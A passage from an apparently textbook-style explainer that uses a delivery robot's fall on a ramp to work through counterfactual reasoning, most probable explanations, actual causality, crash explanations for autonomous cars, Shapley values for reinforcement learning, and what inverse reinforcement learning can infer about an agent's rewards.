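On another morning the camera reports "dry". The ramp has an expected utility of 9.58, compared with 7 for the corridor, so the robot takes the ramp and falls halfway up. The person waiting for the parcel asks why it fell.

In a decision model, an outcome depends on the decision, the state of the world and chance. The robot chose the ramp and fell. The floor may have been slippery, regardless of the camera's reading. Even on a floor that isn't slippery, one ramp run in a hundred ends in a fall for reasons the model leaves out. Answering why the robot fell requires estimating how much each factor contributed, using the fall itself as part of the evidence.

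### Was the floor slippery?

The "dry" report had lowered the probability of a slippery floor to 0.014. The robot's fall raises that probability again, because the robot falls thirty times as often on a slippery ramp as on a fine one.

P(slippery | dry, fall) = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.003 / 0.0102 ≈ 0.29

This is the earlier calculation for a "dry" report, with each product multiplied by the probability of a fall on the ramp. The fall makes a slippery floor about twenty times as likely as it was before. But an ordinary slip on a fine floor still has a probability of 0.71, more than twice that of a wet patch the camera missed, so the camera is probably not to blame.

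The decision was certainly a cause of the fall, since the robot never falls in the corridor. It was also the right decision given the evidence. Suppose the designers responded by sending the robot through the corridor on dry mornings too. Over a thousand such mornings, they would prevent about 14 falls and gain 27 units each time (the difference between −20 and 7), or roughly 380 units. They would also make about 986 early deliveries late and lose 3 units each time, or nearly 3,000 units.

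### Infer, change, recompute

To find out what would have prevented the fall, we need a counterfactual calculation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines counterfactuals by a three-step procedure called abduction, action and prediction. The procedure requires a structural causal model, in which a fixed rule determines each variable from other variables and random noise.

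For the robot, the noise can be a number N drawn at random between 0 and 1 on each run. On a slippery ramp the robot falls if N is below 0.3, and on a safe one it falls if N is below 0.01. These rules reproduce the model's fall rates. Suppose someone asks whether the robot would still have fallen if a caretaker had made the ramp safe with grit.

1. Infer the hidden state from what happened (abduction). With probability 0.71 the floor was fine and N was below 0.01. With probability 0.29 the floor was slippery and N was below 0.3.
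2. Change one thing (action). Set the floor to "fine", whatever it was before, and leave the route and N alone.
3. Recompute the outcome (prediction). The robot now falls only if N is below 0.01. If the floor had been fine all along, that is certain. If it had been slippery, the probability is 0.01/0.3, or one in thirty. The total is 0.71 + 0.29/30 ≈ 0.72.

The grit would therefore have prevented the fall with a probability of only 0.28. The same procedure answers other questions about that morning.

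| Change | Probability that the robot would have stayed upright |
| --- | --- |
| The robot takes the corridor | 1 |
| The camera reports "wet" | 1 |
| The camera never makes mistakes | 0.29 |
| The caretaker grits the ramp | 0.28 |

If the camera had reported "wet", the robot would have gone to the corridor and not fallen, even if the floor was fine. A perfect camera would have prevented the fall only if the floor was slippery. This fall is therefore a weak reason to replace the camera, since a perfect one would probably have made no difference.

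*Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that the answers depend heavily on how the model treats noise. Suppose the robot had waited five minutes and then taken the ramp, with the floor unchanged. If N stands for something lasting, such as a worn wheel, the robot would have fallen again. If N stands for a momentary slip, we need to draw N again, and the probability of a fall is 0.29 × 0.3 + 0.71 × 0.01 ≈ 0.094. Both versions fit the same fall rates, so an engineer may not be able to tell which is right from the robot's log of past runs and might have to inspect the wheel.

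The 0.095 figure also applies to a second robot that reaches the ramp just after the accident, before the camera takes another picture. Its expected utility on the ramp is about 7.14, still slightly higher than in the corridor.

Leaving out a step changes which question the procedure answers. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the procedure yields only associations without the action step, and without abduction it predicts the effect of an intervention in general. For the ramp after a "dry" report, that general prediction is a fall probability of 0.014, which does not account for the evidence the fall provides about this particular floor.

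Some recent AI systems make this second mistake. Driving world models generate video of what a car's camera would record if the car followed a given path, and the developers of several such models claim they can produce counterfactuals. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording in which a red car emerges from a side street. To find out what would have happened if the recording car had accelerated, users normally give the model the start of the recording and the new path. The model never receives the later frames that show the red car, so it can generate a plausible street without it.

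In real traffic, no one can observe what would have happened if a vehicle had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore used CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay the same scene with a different action. Videos from two world models did not match the replays. When the researchers carried over what the later frames had shown, without retraining the models, they recovered much of what was missing. The test covers only the first second or so after the change and keeps all other traffic on fixed paths. Over longer periods, other drivers would react, and the calculation would have to include their reactions.

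### The most probable explanation

Another way to explain an outcome is to use Bayesian network software to find the most probable explanation (MPE), the combination of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it.

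*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) illustrates the most probable explanation (MPE) with the Asia network, a well-known medical example. A patient is short of breath, and the possible causes include bronchitis, lung cancer and tuberculosis. Smoking makes the first two more likely, and a recent trip to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely. Given the breathlessness, the MPE is that the patient smokes and has bronchitis. The MPE also assigns a value to every other variable, including the trip and the X-ray result, although these seem to have little to do with the complaint.

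The most relevant explanation leaves out such details. It is the set of values, of any size, with the highest generalised Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. Bronchitis alone scores highest, at 6.14, so the explanation omits smoking. The next best candidate, a smoker with tuberculosis or cancer, scores only 1.98.

The two methods disagree about the delivery robot. The floor is the only hidden variable in its decision model, and the MPE is that the floor was fine, with probability 0.71. The most relevant explanation is that the floor was slippery, because that makes the evidence 3.75 times more likely. A "dry" report followed by a fall on the ramp has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 on a slippery floor and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 on a fine one. The MPE is still a fine floor because slippery floors are rare. An accident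 report that gives only one of these answers could easily mislead its readers, and it would be more useful to give them the 0.29 probability that the floor was slippery.

New evidence for one cause can also make another less likely, which Derks and de Waal call explaining away. If a patient has either tuberculosis or cancer, confirming tuberculosis lowers the probability of cancer. Similarly, finding a broken wheel that would have toppled the robot on any floor would make a slippery floor less likely.

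Cox calls all these explanations passive because they explain observations by other observations, not by decisions or interventions. In the Asia network, one candidate explanation for breathlessness, with a score of 1.56, is a trip to Asia together with an abnormal X-ray. The X-ray is evidence of a disease that affects breathing, but altering the image would not help the patient breathe. Finding an MPE completes only the inference step of the three-step procedure. It can suggest what the floor was probably like, but we still have to change something and recompute to learn what would have prevented the fall.

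### When "but for" fails

The statement that the ramp caused the fall relies on the "but for" test from law, since the robot would not have fallen but for the choice of the ramp. This test often works, but *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. The test therefore implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

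Halpern and Judea Pearl defined "actual cause", the cause of a particular event, to deal with such cases. The definition has had several versions. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an event φ in a causal model M and a situation u if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- **AC2:** There is another value x′ of X, and a set W of other variables (which may be empty), such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
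- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in that model and situation, ← means "set to", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The situation u fixes the values of all inputs from outside the model, including noise such as N.

The "but for" test is the special case of AC2 in which W is empty. Showing that Suzy's throw was a cause requires a nonempty W. Besides the two throws, the model needs a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and another for whether Billy's does. Billy's rock did not hit, because the bottle was already broken. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, no rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we instead suppose that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and the bottle breaks whichever facts about that day we hold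 fixed, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest. Changing either alone makes no difference, so under the 2015 version the two together are the cause and each is part of it. The same holds when two warnings keep a robot off the ramp and either would have been enough.

The delivery robot's fall is a simpler case. Choosing the ramp was a "but for" cause, so it counts as a cause under every version of the definition. The "dry" report was also a cause, even though it was probably accurate. A slippery floor was a cause only if the floor was slippery and N was at least 0.01. Nobody observed these facts about u, but the probability that both hold is 0.28.

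What counts as a cause under the definition depends on the model. Without variables for whose rock hits, the model would treat Suzy's and Billy's throws alike. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and some results remain odd. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. All versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although without it there would have been no poison. Halpern uses judgements about what is normal to deal with such cases. Anyone who investigates an accident with this definition relies partly on the model builder's choices.

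### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Accident investigators usually want to know both why a crash happened and whether anything could have prevented it. In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) consider the second question harder. They discuss the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and list changes that might have prevented it, such as a different sensitivity setting in the software, daylight, or a slower pedestrian.

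*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into two definitions. In its example, a simulated car steered by a neural network crashes on a track with obstacles. The causal model has a variable for each obstacle (1 if present, 0 if removed) and an outcome variable O, which is 1 if the car crashes in the same way as before.

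A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when no others are on the track. If u₀ is the empty track, the condition for a set S is (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1). A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene, u₁, prevents the crash. For a set R, the condition is (M, u₁) ⊨ [R ← 0](O = 0). A set is minimal if no proper subset of it meets the same condition.

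In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the accident, but removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two could not have caused the crash by themselves. An engineer should keep 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest to find more examples of the failure, but move 1 and 3 to make the track safe.

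*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same group, covered only sufficient explanations. It identified two mistakes that also matter for necessary explanations. The first is including obstacles that the car never got close enough to detect. The second is not restricting the explanation to the same type of crash, since a car that misses one obstacle may hit another. In 32 simulated crashes with 6 to 15 obstacles, the median size of the smallest sufficient explanation was two or three obstacles.

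Finding a smallest set by brute force requires simulating a great many combinations. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search for a necessary explanation as follows.

1. Simulate 50 variants of the scene, each with some randomly chosen obstacles removed.
2. Keep the sets whose removal made the original crash disappear, and discard any that contain a smaller successful set.
3. Give each obstacle a degree of responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it. Obstacles in none of the sets score 0.
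4. Starting from the original scene, remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash disappears.
5. Search within the removed obstacles for a smaller set that also works.

The 50 trial runs give only rough estimates of responsibility, but the estimates affect only the order of the search. A poor ranking therefore slows the search but can't produce a false explanation.

The researchers tested the method on 12 tracks in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, and three in the more realistic MetaDrive, with 100 crashes per track and 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. They ruled out removing the obstacle that the car had hit, since that would have been a trivial answer. The guided search needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, though the size of the reduction varied widely.

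They then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene in which the car doesn't crash, by shifting only the obstacles in the explanation. They compared this with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past runs which scenes the car can handle. Each method had 400 simulation runs. The table shows some results for scenes with 19 obstacles. "Distance" is how far the new scene is from the original, so lower is better.

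| Track | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search | Distance, necessary explanations | Distance, DeCaF | Distance, random changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteRacer, segmented, short and narrow | 3,169 | 2,305 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| LiteRacer, lane shift, short and wide | 286 | 110 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 340 | 324 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 799 | 713 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

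Necessary explanations led to the closest scene in 74 of the 75 combinations. In LiteRacer, random changes also always found a scene without the crash, so the benefit of necessary explanations there was that the change was smaller. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but necessary explanations had the highest success rate. A companion paper, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, includes distance in the definition of responsibility, so that responsibility depends on the size of the shift needed to avoid a crash as well as the number of obstacles.

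These results cover only the state of the world, one of the three things an outcome depends on. The researchers treat the neural network as a black box, so a necessary explanation identifies the obstacles that mattered but not why the network steered as it did. They also assume that the same scene always produces the same result. That assumption fails for the delivery robot, which falls once in a hundred runs even when nothing is wrong with the ramp. If someone removed a puddle and reran the robot once, it would nearly always finish without falling, whether or not the puddle had caused the original fall.

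### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The methods so far show what would have changed the result. We can also ask how much each piece of the agent's information contributed to it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier work of this kind often confused three targets of explanation: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. A feature can matter a lot for one and not at all for another.

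Their tool is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. For player i in a game with n players, it is:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

C ranges over all groups without player i, |C| is the number of players in C, and v(C) is what C achieves on its own. The formula gives the average amount player i adds on joining, over all possible orders in which the players can join one at a time.

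For example, suppose a parliament has 100 seats, with two parties holding 49 each and a third holding 2, and a law needs a majority. Any two parties can pass a law and none can alone, so a party makes the difference only when it joins second. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as each of the others. Shapley proved that no other division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who always add the same amount get equal shares, players who add nothing get nothing, and when games are combined in a weighted sum, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in the separate games.

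Beechey and colleagues treat the features that an agent observes as the players. In their main example, a self-driving vehicle follows road signs that give a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. The vehicle loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so it can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. Going left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map. The table shows the credit for direction and distance, which is equal in this example.

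| Junction | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (points expected from acting on the sign) | Prediction (forecast of the points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second: left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The first sign affects where the vehicle goes but not how well it does, since both routes are equally short. Seeing the sign also lowers the forecast from 8.5 points, the average for the two junctions, to 8, because the sign shows that the vehicle is still at the junction worth 8.

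Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the opposite case. When both sides play perfectly, every game ends in a draw, so no square helps predict the result. But when the opponent has two in a row, those two squares matter most for the outcome, because a player who overlooked them would lose.

The same calculation works for the delivery robot on a morning with a "wet" report. The report is the robot's only feature, so its Shapley value is the difference between having the report and not having it. Averaged over all mornings, the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.27. The report raises this to 1, so it contributes +0.73 to behaviour. If the robot chose at those average rates on a "wet" morning, its expected utility would be 0.73 × 6.8 + 0.27 × 7 ≈ 6.85. With the report it is 7, so the report contributes about +0.15 to the outcome. Without the report, the forecast is the average over all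 mornings, 8.88, so the report contributes 7 − 8.88 = −1.88 to the prediction. The report therefore lowers the forecast even though it raises the robot's expected utility that morning. If a method presented the contribution to the prediction as the contribution to the outcome, someone could think that the robot would do better without its camera.

In this framework, "outcome" means the result the agent can expect before chance affects what happens. The framework therefore cannot explain why the robot fell on one dry morning and arrived safely on the next. Explaining that difference requires the three-step calculation.

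The credits also depend on an assumption about what the agent would do if it couldn't see a feature. By default, Beechey and colleagues average the agent's behaviour over all the situations that match the features it can still see. In the road-sign example, "10 miles" always appears with "right", so distance gets half the credit for the turn even if the vehicle looks only at the arrow. That credit fairly measures how informative the distance is, but it doesn't faithfully explain the vehicle's choice. Drawing the missing features independently of the visible ones would instead give an unused distance no credit, but it would require testing the agent on signs that don't exist, such as one pointing left and reading 10 miles.

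## Tying beliefs and utilities to observable evidence

The robot avoided the ramp because the corridor had the higher expected utility, but this explanation is of little use to a listener, who can't find the number 7 by inspecting the building. The number also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the designers doubled every utility and added 5, arriving early would be worth 25, arriving late 19 and a fall −35. The corridor would then score 19 instead of 7 and the ramp 18.6 instead of 6.8, but every choice the robot makes would stay the same.

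The gap between the two options is no more informative, because it grows from 0.2 to 0.4 when the scale changes. Only the ratios between gaps stay fixed, and they have a meaning that people can check.

### A threshold and a log

As the break-even gamble showed, the ramp is the better option only if the probability of a fall, p, is below 0.10. The new scale gives the same threshold, since the ramp is worth 25 − 60p and the corridor 19. Given the designers' preferences, "the corridor had the higher expected utility" therefore means that after a "wet" report the robot would fall on the ramp more than one time in ten, which anyone can test by counting falls. The preferences are also easier to discuss in this form, since a manager can object to risking one fall to avoid ten late deliveries without knowing about utilities.

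Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the usual way to estimate such a probability from a log:

estimated P(s′ | s, a) = (times that action a in state s led to s′) / (times that the agent took a in state s)

The estimate approaches the true probability as the log grows, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The delivery robot never takes the ramp after a "wet" report, so the estimate for that case has a denominator of zero. Someone has to run a trial to get the data, preferably with an empty box.

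Suppose the robot falls in 16 of 150 trial ramp runs after "wet" reports. The rate is 16/150, or about 0.107. Its standard error is √(0.107 × 0.893 / 150) ≈ 0.025, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.107 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or about 0.06 to 0.16. The ramp would be worth 8.2 at the lower end of the interval and 5.2 at the upper end. The best estimate favours the corridor, but the threshold of 0.10 is well inside the interval, so the trial does not settle the decision. If the true rate is 0.107, it would take more than 8,000 runs, and nearly 900 falls, to get an interval that excludes 0.10.

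The choice after a "dry" report needs much less evidence. If the robot fell in 2 of 150 such runs, the interval would end below 0.05, which clearly favors the ramp because the threshold is 0.1. A good answer about the wet morning would give the threshold, the count and the uncertainty: the ramp is worth taking only if the robot falls in fewer than one run in ten, and it fell in 16 of 150, which is too close to the threshold to show whether the ramp is the better choice.

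### What choices can establish

The delivery robot's log contains evidence about how often the robot falls, but not about how bad a fall is. The robot's designers can look up its utilities in a file. For an agent without such a file, the classical source of evidence is the agent's choices. Results called representation theorems connect these choices to probabilities and utilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to gambles with known probabilities. If an agent meets the five conditions described earlier, some utility function ranks all the gambles as the agent does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that only the scale of that function is arbitrary. An observer could therefore find the relative utility of arriving late by raising the break-even gamble's chance of a fall until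 the agent switches.

The probability that a real floor is slippery is not known in advance. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) addresses this by starting from preferences among acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world. If those preferences meet Savage's consistency conditions, they determine a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. Suppose an agent can bet either that the floor is slippery or that a ball drawn from an urn will be red, and the prize is the same. If it bets on the floor when fewer than a third of the balls are red, and on the urn when more than a third are, it acts as if the probability of a slippery floor is 1/3.

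Watson (2022) states in *Rational Shapley Values* that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and its preferences meet conditions much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

A robot that looks up every choice in an enormous table calculates nothing, like the robot with the fixed rule, yet its choices could meet all the conditions. We could derive probabilities and utilities from those choices and use them to predict others. But the robot would only be choosing as if it used them, so they would not faithfully explain its choices.

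The theorems also require far more data than a log contains, since they assume preferences among all possible options, including ones that nobody will ever offer. And Savage's unique probabilities depend on the assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. Without it, even complete data don't determine the agent's beliefs. Suppose a second robot considers a slippery floor as likely as a fine one but cares half as much about anything that happens when the floor is slippery. Its utilities are multiplied by 2/3 on slippery floors and by 4/3 on fine ones. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3, the same weights as in the original calculation. Every expected utility is therefore the same as before, and the two robots always make the same choices.

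### One choice, two explanations

A single observed choice establishes much less about an agent's beliefs and utilities than the theorems suggest. The agent chooses the corridor whenever p × (10 − u(fall)) is greater than 3, where p is the probability of a fall on the ramp. In the decision model, the fall probability is 0.107 and a fall is valued at −20, which gives 0.107 × 30 = 3.2. A fall probability of 0.05 with a fall valued at −60 gives 0.05 × 70 = 3.5, which also favours the corridor. This second explanation makes the ramp about half as risky and a fall much worse. The first explanation is a reason to improve the ramp, whereas the second is a reason to ask whether the designers set the penalty too high.

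An engineer can tell them apart by entering a measured fall risk of 0.07 into both robots' models. The ramp is then worth 7.9 to the first robot, which takes it, and 5.1 to the second, which stays in the corridor.

If either an agent's beliefs or its utilities are already known, its choices can identify the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that picks one of two treatments and scores points for curing the patient. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. The experimenter sets that variable to 1 with probability α and watches the agent's choice as α changes. An optimal agent switches treatments at the value of α where their expected utilities are equal, and solving that equation gives the agent's implicit estimates of how well the treatments work.

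The same method would work on the delivery robot. With the camera off, an engineer could tell the robot that the floor is slippery with probability α. The robot would switch from the ramp to the corridor at α ≈ 0.31. Suppose the engineer knows the utilities, and hence the threshold of 0.10, and also knows that the robot expects to fall in 1 per cent of runs on a fine floor. Its expected fall rate x on a slippery floor then follows from 0.31x + 0.69 × 0.01 = 0.10, which gives x ≈ 0.30. The inference assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. If the robot is also biased towards the corridor, the engineer will mistake that bias for a belief that the ramp is dangerous.

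### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends this kind of inference to MDPs by trying to recover an agent's reward function, which assigns a number to each step, from the agent's policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the set of all reward functions that make an observed policy optimal and found that it is large, a problem they called degeneracy. As Cao and colleagues point out, the set even includes a constant reward, which fits any log of the agent's actions because it makes every action equally good.

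Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the constant reward and is easy to compute. But it is only a convention for picking one answer, and it would not fit an agent whose options really were nearly equal, like the delivery robot on its wet morning.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is much worse if we don't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Three simple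 pairs fit any behaviour at all:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent earns a point whenever it does what π prescribes, and its planner maximises points.
- The agent loses a point whenever it does what π prescribes, and its planner minimises points.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair would not rule out these three odd ones, because they are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour could be. A realistic account of human biases and values would be more complex, and it would have a mirror image of nearly the same complexity, in which both the values and the planner are reversed. They conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

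The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because a description's complexity depends on the language it is written in, and the argument applies only to "reasonable" languages. The basic theorem doesn't have this restriction. But both are about observers who see only behaviour. An engineer who can read the delivery robot's program knows its planner and can rule out the three pairs above.

### What remains open when the planner is known

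Much of the later work assumes a particular planner, usually one that makes mistakes in a regular way. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the better one. If the delivery robot worked like this with β = 1, it would take the corridor on 55 per cent of wet mornings and the ramp on 45 per cent. The natural logarithm of 55/45 is about 0.2, so an observer could infer that the corridor's value is 0.2 higher than the ramp's, but not whether the two values are 7 and 6.8 or −99.8 and −100.

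Cao and colleagues determined exactly what stays open for a closely related planner, which receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For a policy π, pick any number v(s) for each state s. Then the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces that policy. Here λ is the weight of the bonus, and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With n states, n numbers are free. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone never determines the reward more closely than this. The freedom is called potential shaping, and it works like a deposit. If the robot earned 5 points for entering the lobby and repaid them, adjusted for discounting, on leaving, its best route would never change. No record of its routes could therefore show whether it likes being in the lobby.

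If every v(s) is zero, the reward is just the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) singles this out as an especially simple reward that fits. It fits perfectly but is worthless as an explanation, because under it the robot takes the corridor to get more points for doing what it usually does.

Skalse and colleagues compared several sources of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a fixed environment.

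| Evidence | What remains open about the reward |
| --- | --- |
| All the actions that are optimal in each state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action if the average stays the same |
| Preferences between gambles over whole histories | Scale, potential shaping with equal deposits in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
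| Noisy choices between any two possible stretches of history | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Error-free choices between stretches of history show only which option an agent prefers. Noisy choices carry more information because the error rate also shows how strongly the agent prefers it, provided the noise has exactly the assumed form. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that choices can also appear random because the observer lacks some of the agent's information. Someone without the camera reports would see the delivery robot take the ramp on 73 per cent of mornings and might infer a mild preference for it, even though the reports fully determine the robot's choice.

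The second row of the table raises a serious problem for explanations. On wet mornings the ramp is worth 6.8 on average, because early arrivals count 10 and falls −20. A second robot that values any ramp run after a "wet" report at 6.8, whether or not it falls, would behave identically. So as long as conditions stay the same, no record of the original robot's choices supports the claim that it was trying to avoid a fall. If a caretaker grits the ramp, the original robot expects 9.7 from the ramp and takes it, while the indifferent one still expects 6.8 and stays in the corridor. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment may provide almost no information about the right action in an environment that behaves differently.

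### Evidence that narrows the set

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the inference. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations were 16 to 24 per cent better on a measure of route quality. Any reward function that leads to good recommendations is enough for that purpose. Predicting behaviour under new conditions is more demanding. Rawat and Rust describe research that used the inferred preferences of Danish car buyers to estimate the effects of cutting the tax on new cars, although that tax had hardly varied in the past. Explaining a decision is also demanding, because it requires identifying the agent's reason. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between imitating an agent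 and understanding its motives.

The most useful remedy is to vary the environment, as with the grit. Cao and colleagues prove that observing decisions made with the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that function up to an added constant. Their result covers rewards that depend only on the state and the action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two or three experts who share a reward function but act in different environments, and confirms that observing them, however long, cannot determine the constant. An explanation doesn't need it, because adding a constant changes no choice.

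Combining different kinds of evidence also helps, but only if each resolves something the others leave open. Skalse and colleagues found that in a fixed environment, most sources leave much the same questions open. Asking the delivery robot to rank more pairs of routes through an unchanged building may therefore add less information than watching it for one morning when there is grit on the ramp.

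All of these results assume that the observer has the right planner and the right choice set. If the robot's map marked the ramp as closed, an observer who thought it was open would wrongly conclude that the robot had an extreme aversion to falling. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which mistakes about the choice set sometimes made the inference catastrophically wrong. In a companion paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), they consider agents whose impatience changes with the length of the delay, as people's often does. The behaviour of such agents generally doesn't provide enough information to identify even the best policy for them.

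A newer approach estimates preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing repeated games. Its model of mistakes includes imprecise choices, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, planning only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. The method produces a range of plausible preferences that reflects uncertainty about the mistakes, which a single estimate would leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because the researchers had to decide which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes.

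### Building utility from measurable qualities

Engineers who design an agent can avoid much of this detective work by building its utilities from things that people can measure. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, do this for a robot that plans routes through a building. The cost of taking action a in state s is

C(s, a) = Σᵢ kᵢ × QAᵢ(s, a)

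where each QAᵢ is a "quality attribute", such as travel time, and kᵢ is its weight. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

Some qualities are counts of events, such as collisions, and others are ordinary measurements, such as time in minutes. Others, such as intrusiveness, have no natural unit. Designers assign intrusiveness penalties to public, semi-private and private areas, but a total penalty of 7 would mean nothing to a user, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.

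For the delivery robot, the qualities could be late arrivals and falls, with weights of 3 and 30. Taking the corridor means one late arrival, which lowers the utility by 3 from its best possible value of 10. Taking the ramp means 0.107 expected falls, which lowers it by 3.2. The robot still chooses the corridor, but a person can now count every term other than the weights.

To explain a plan, the program searches for alternatives that would improve one quality while worsening the others as little as possible. It aims for a noticeable improvement because users learn little from alternatives that barely differ from the chosen plan. It then fills in a template to explain what the alternative would gain, what it would lose, and that the gain was not worth the loss. In an example from Garlan, a robot chooses a corridor that takes 2 minutes and has a collision probability of 0.05 over one that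 takes 1 minute but has a collision probability of 0.2.

That comparison puts a limit on the hidden weights. The robot gave up a minute to avoid an extra 0.15 chance of a collision, so it must count a collision as at least as bad as about 6.7 minutes of delay (1/0.15). A user can agree or disagree with that trade-off, whereas the weights by themselves are no easier to interpret than utilities. Garlan's slides also show how weights can be chosen. Each stakeholder compares the qualities in pairs, and a program checks the answers for consistency and helps the group negotiate. People can then look up how the weights were chosen.

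Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations online. They gave participants an imaginary set of preferences, in dollars per unit of each quality, and asked whether a robot's plan was the best one available for those preferences. Of 106 recruits, 99 gave valid answers, each judging three plans. Everyone saw each plan with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 people also saw the explanations with alternatives.

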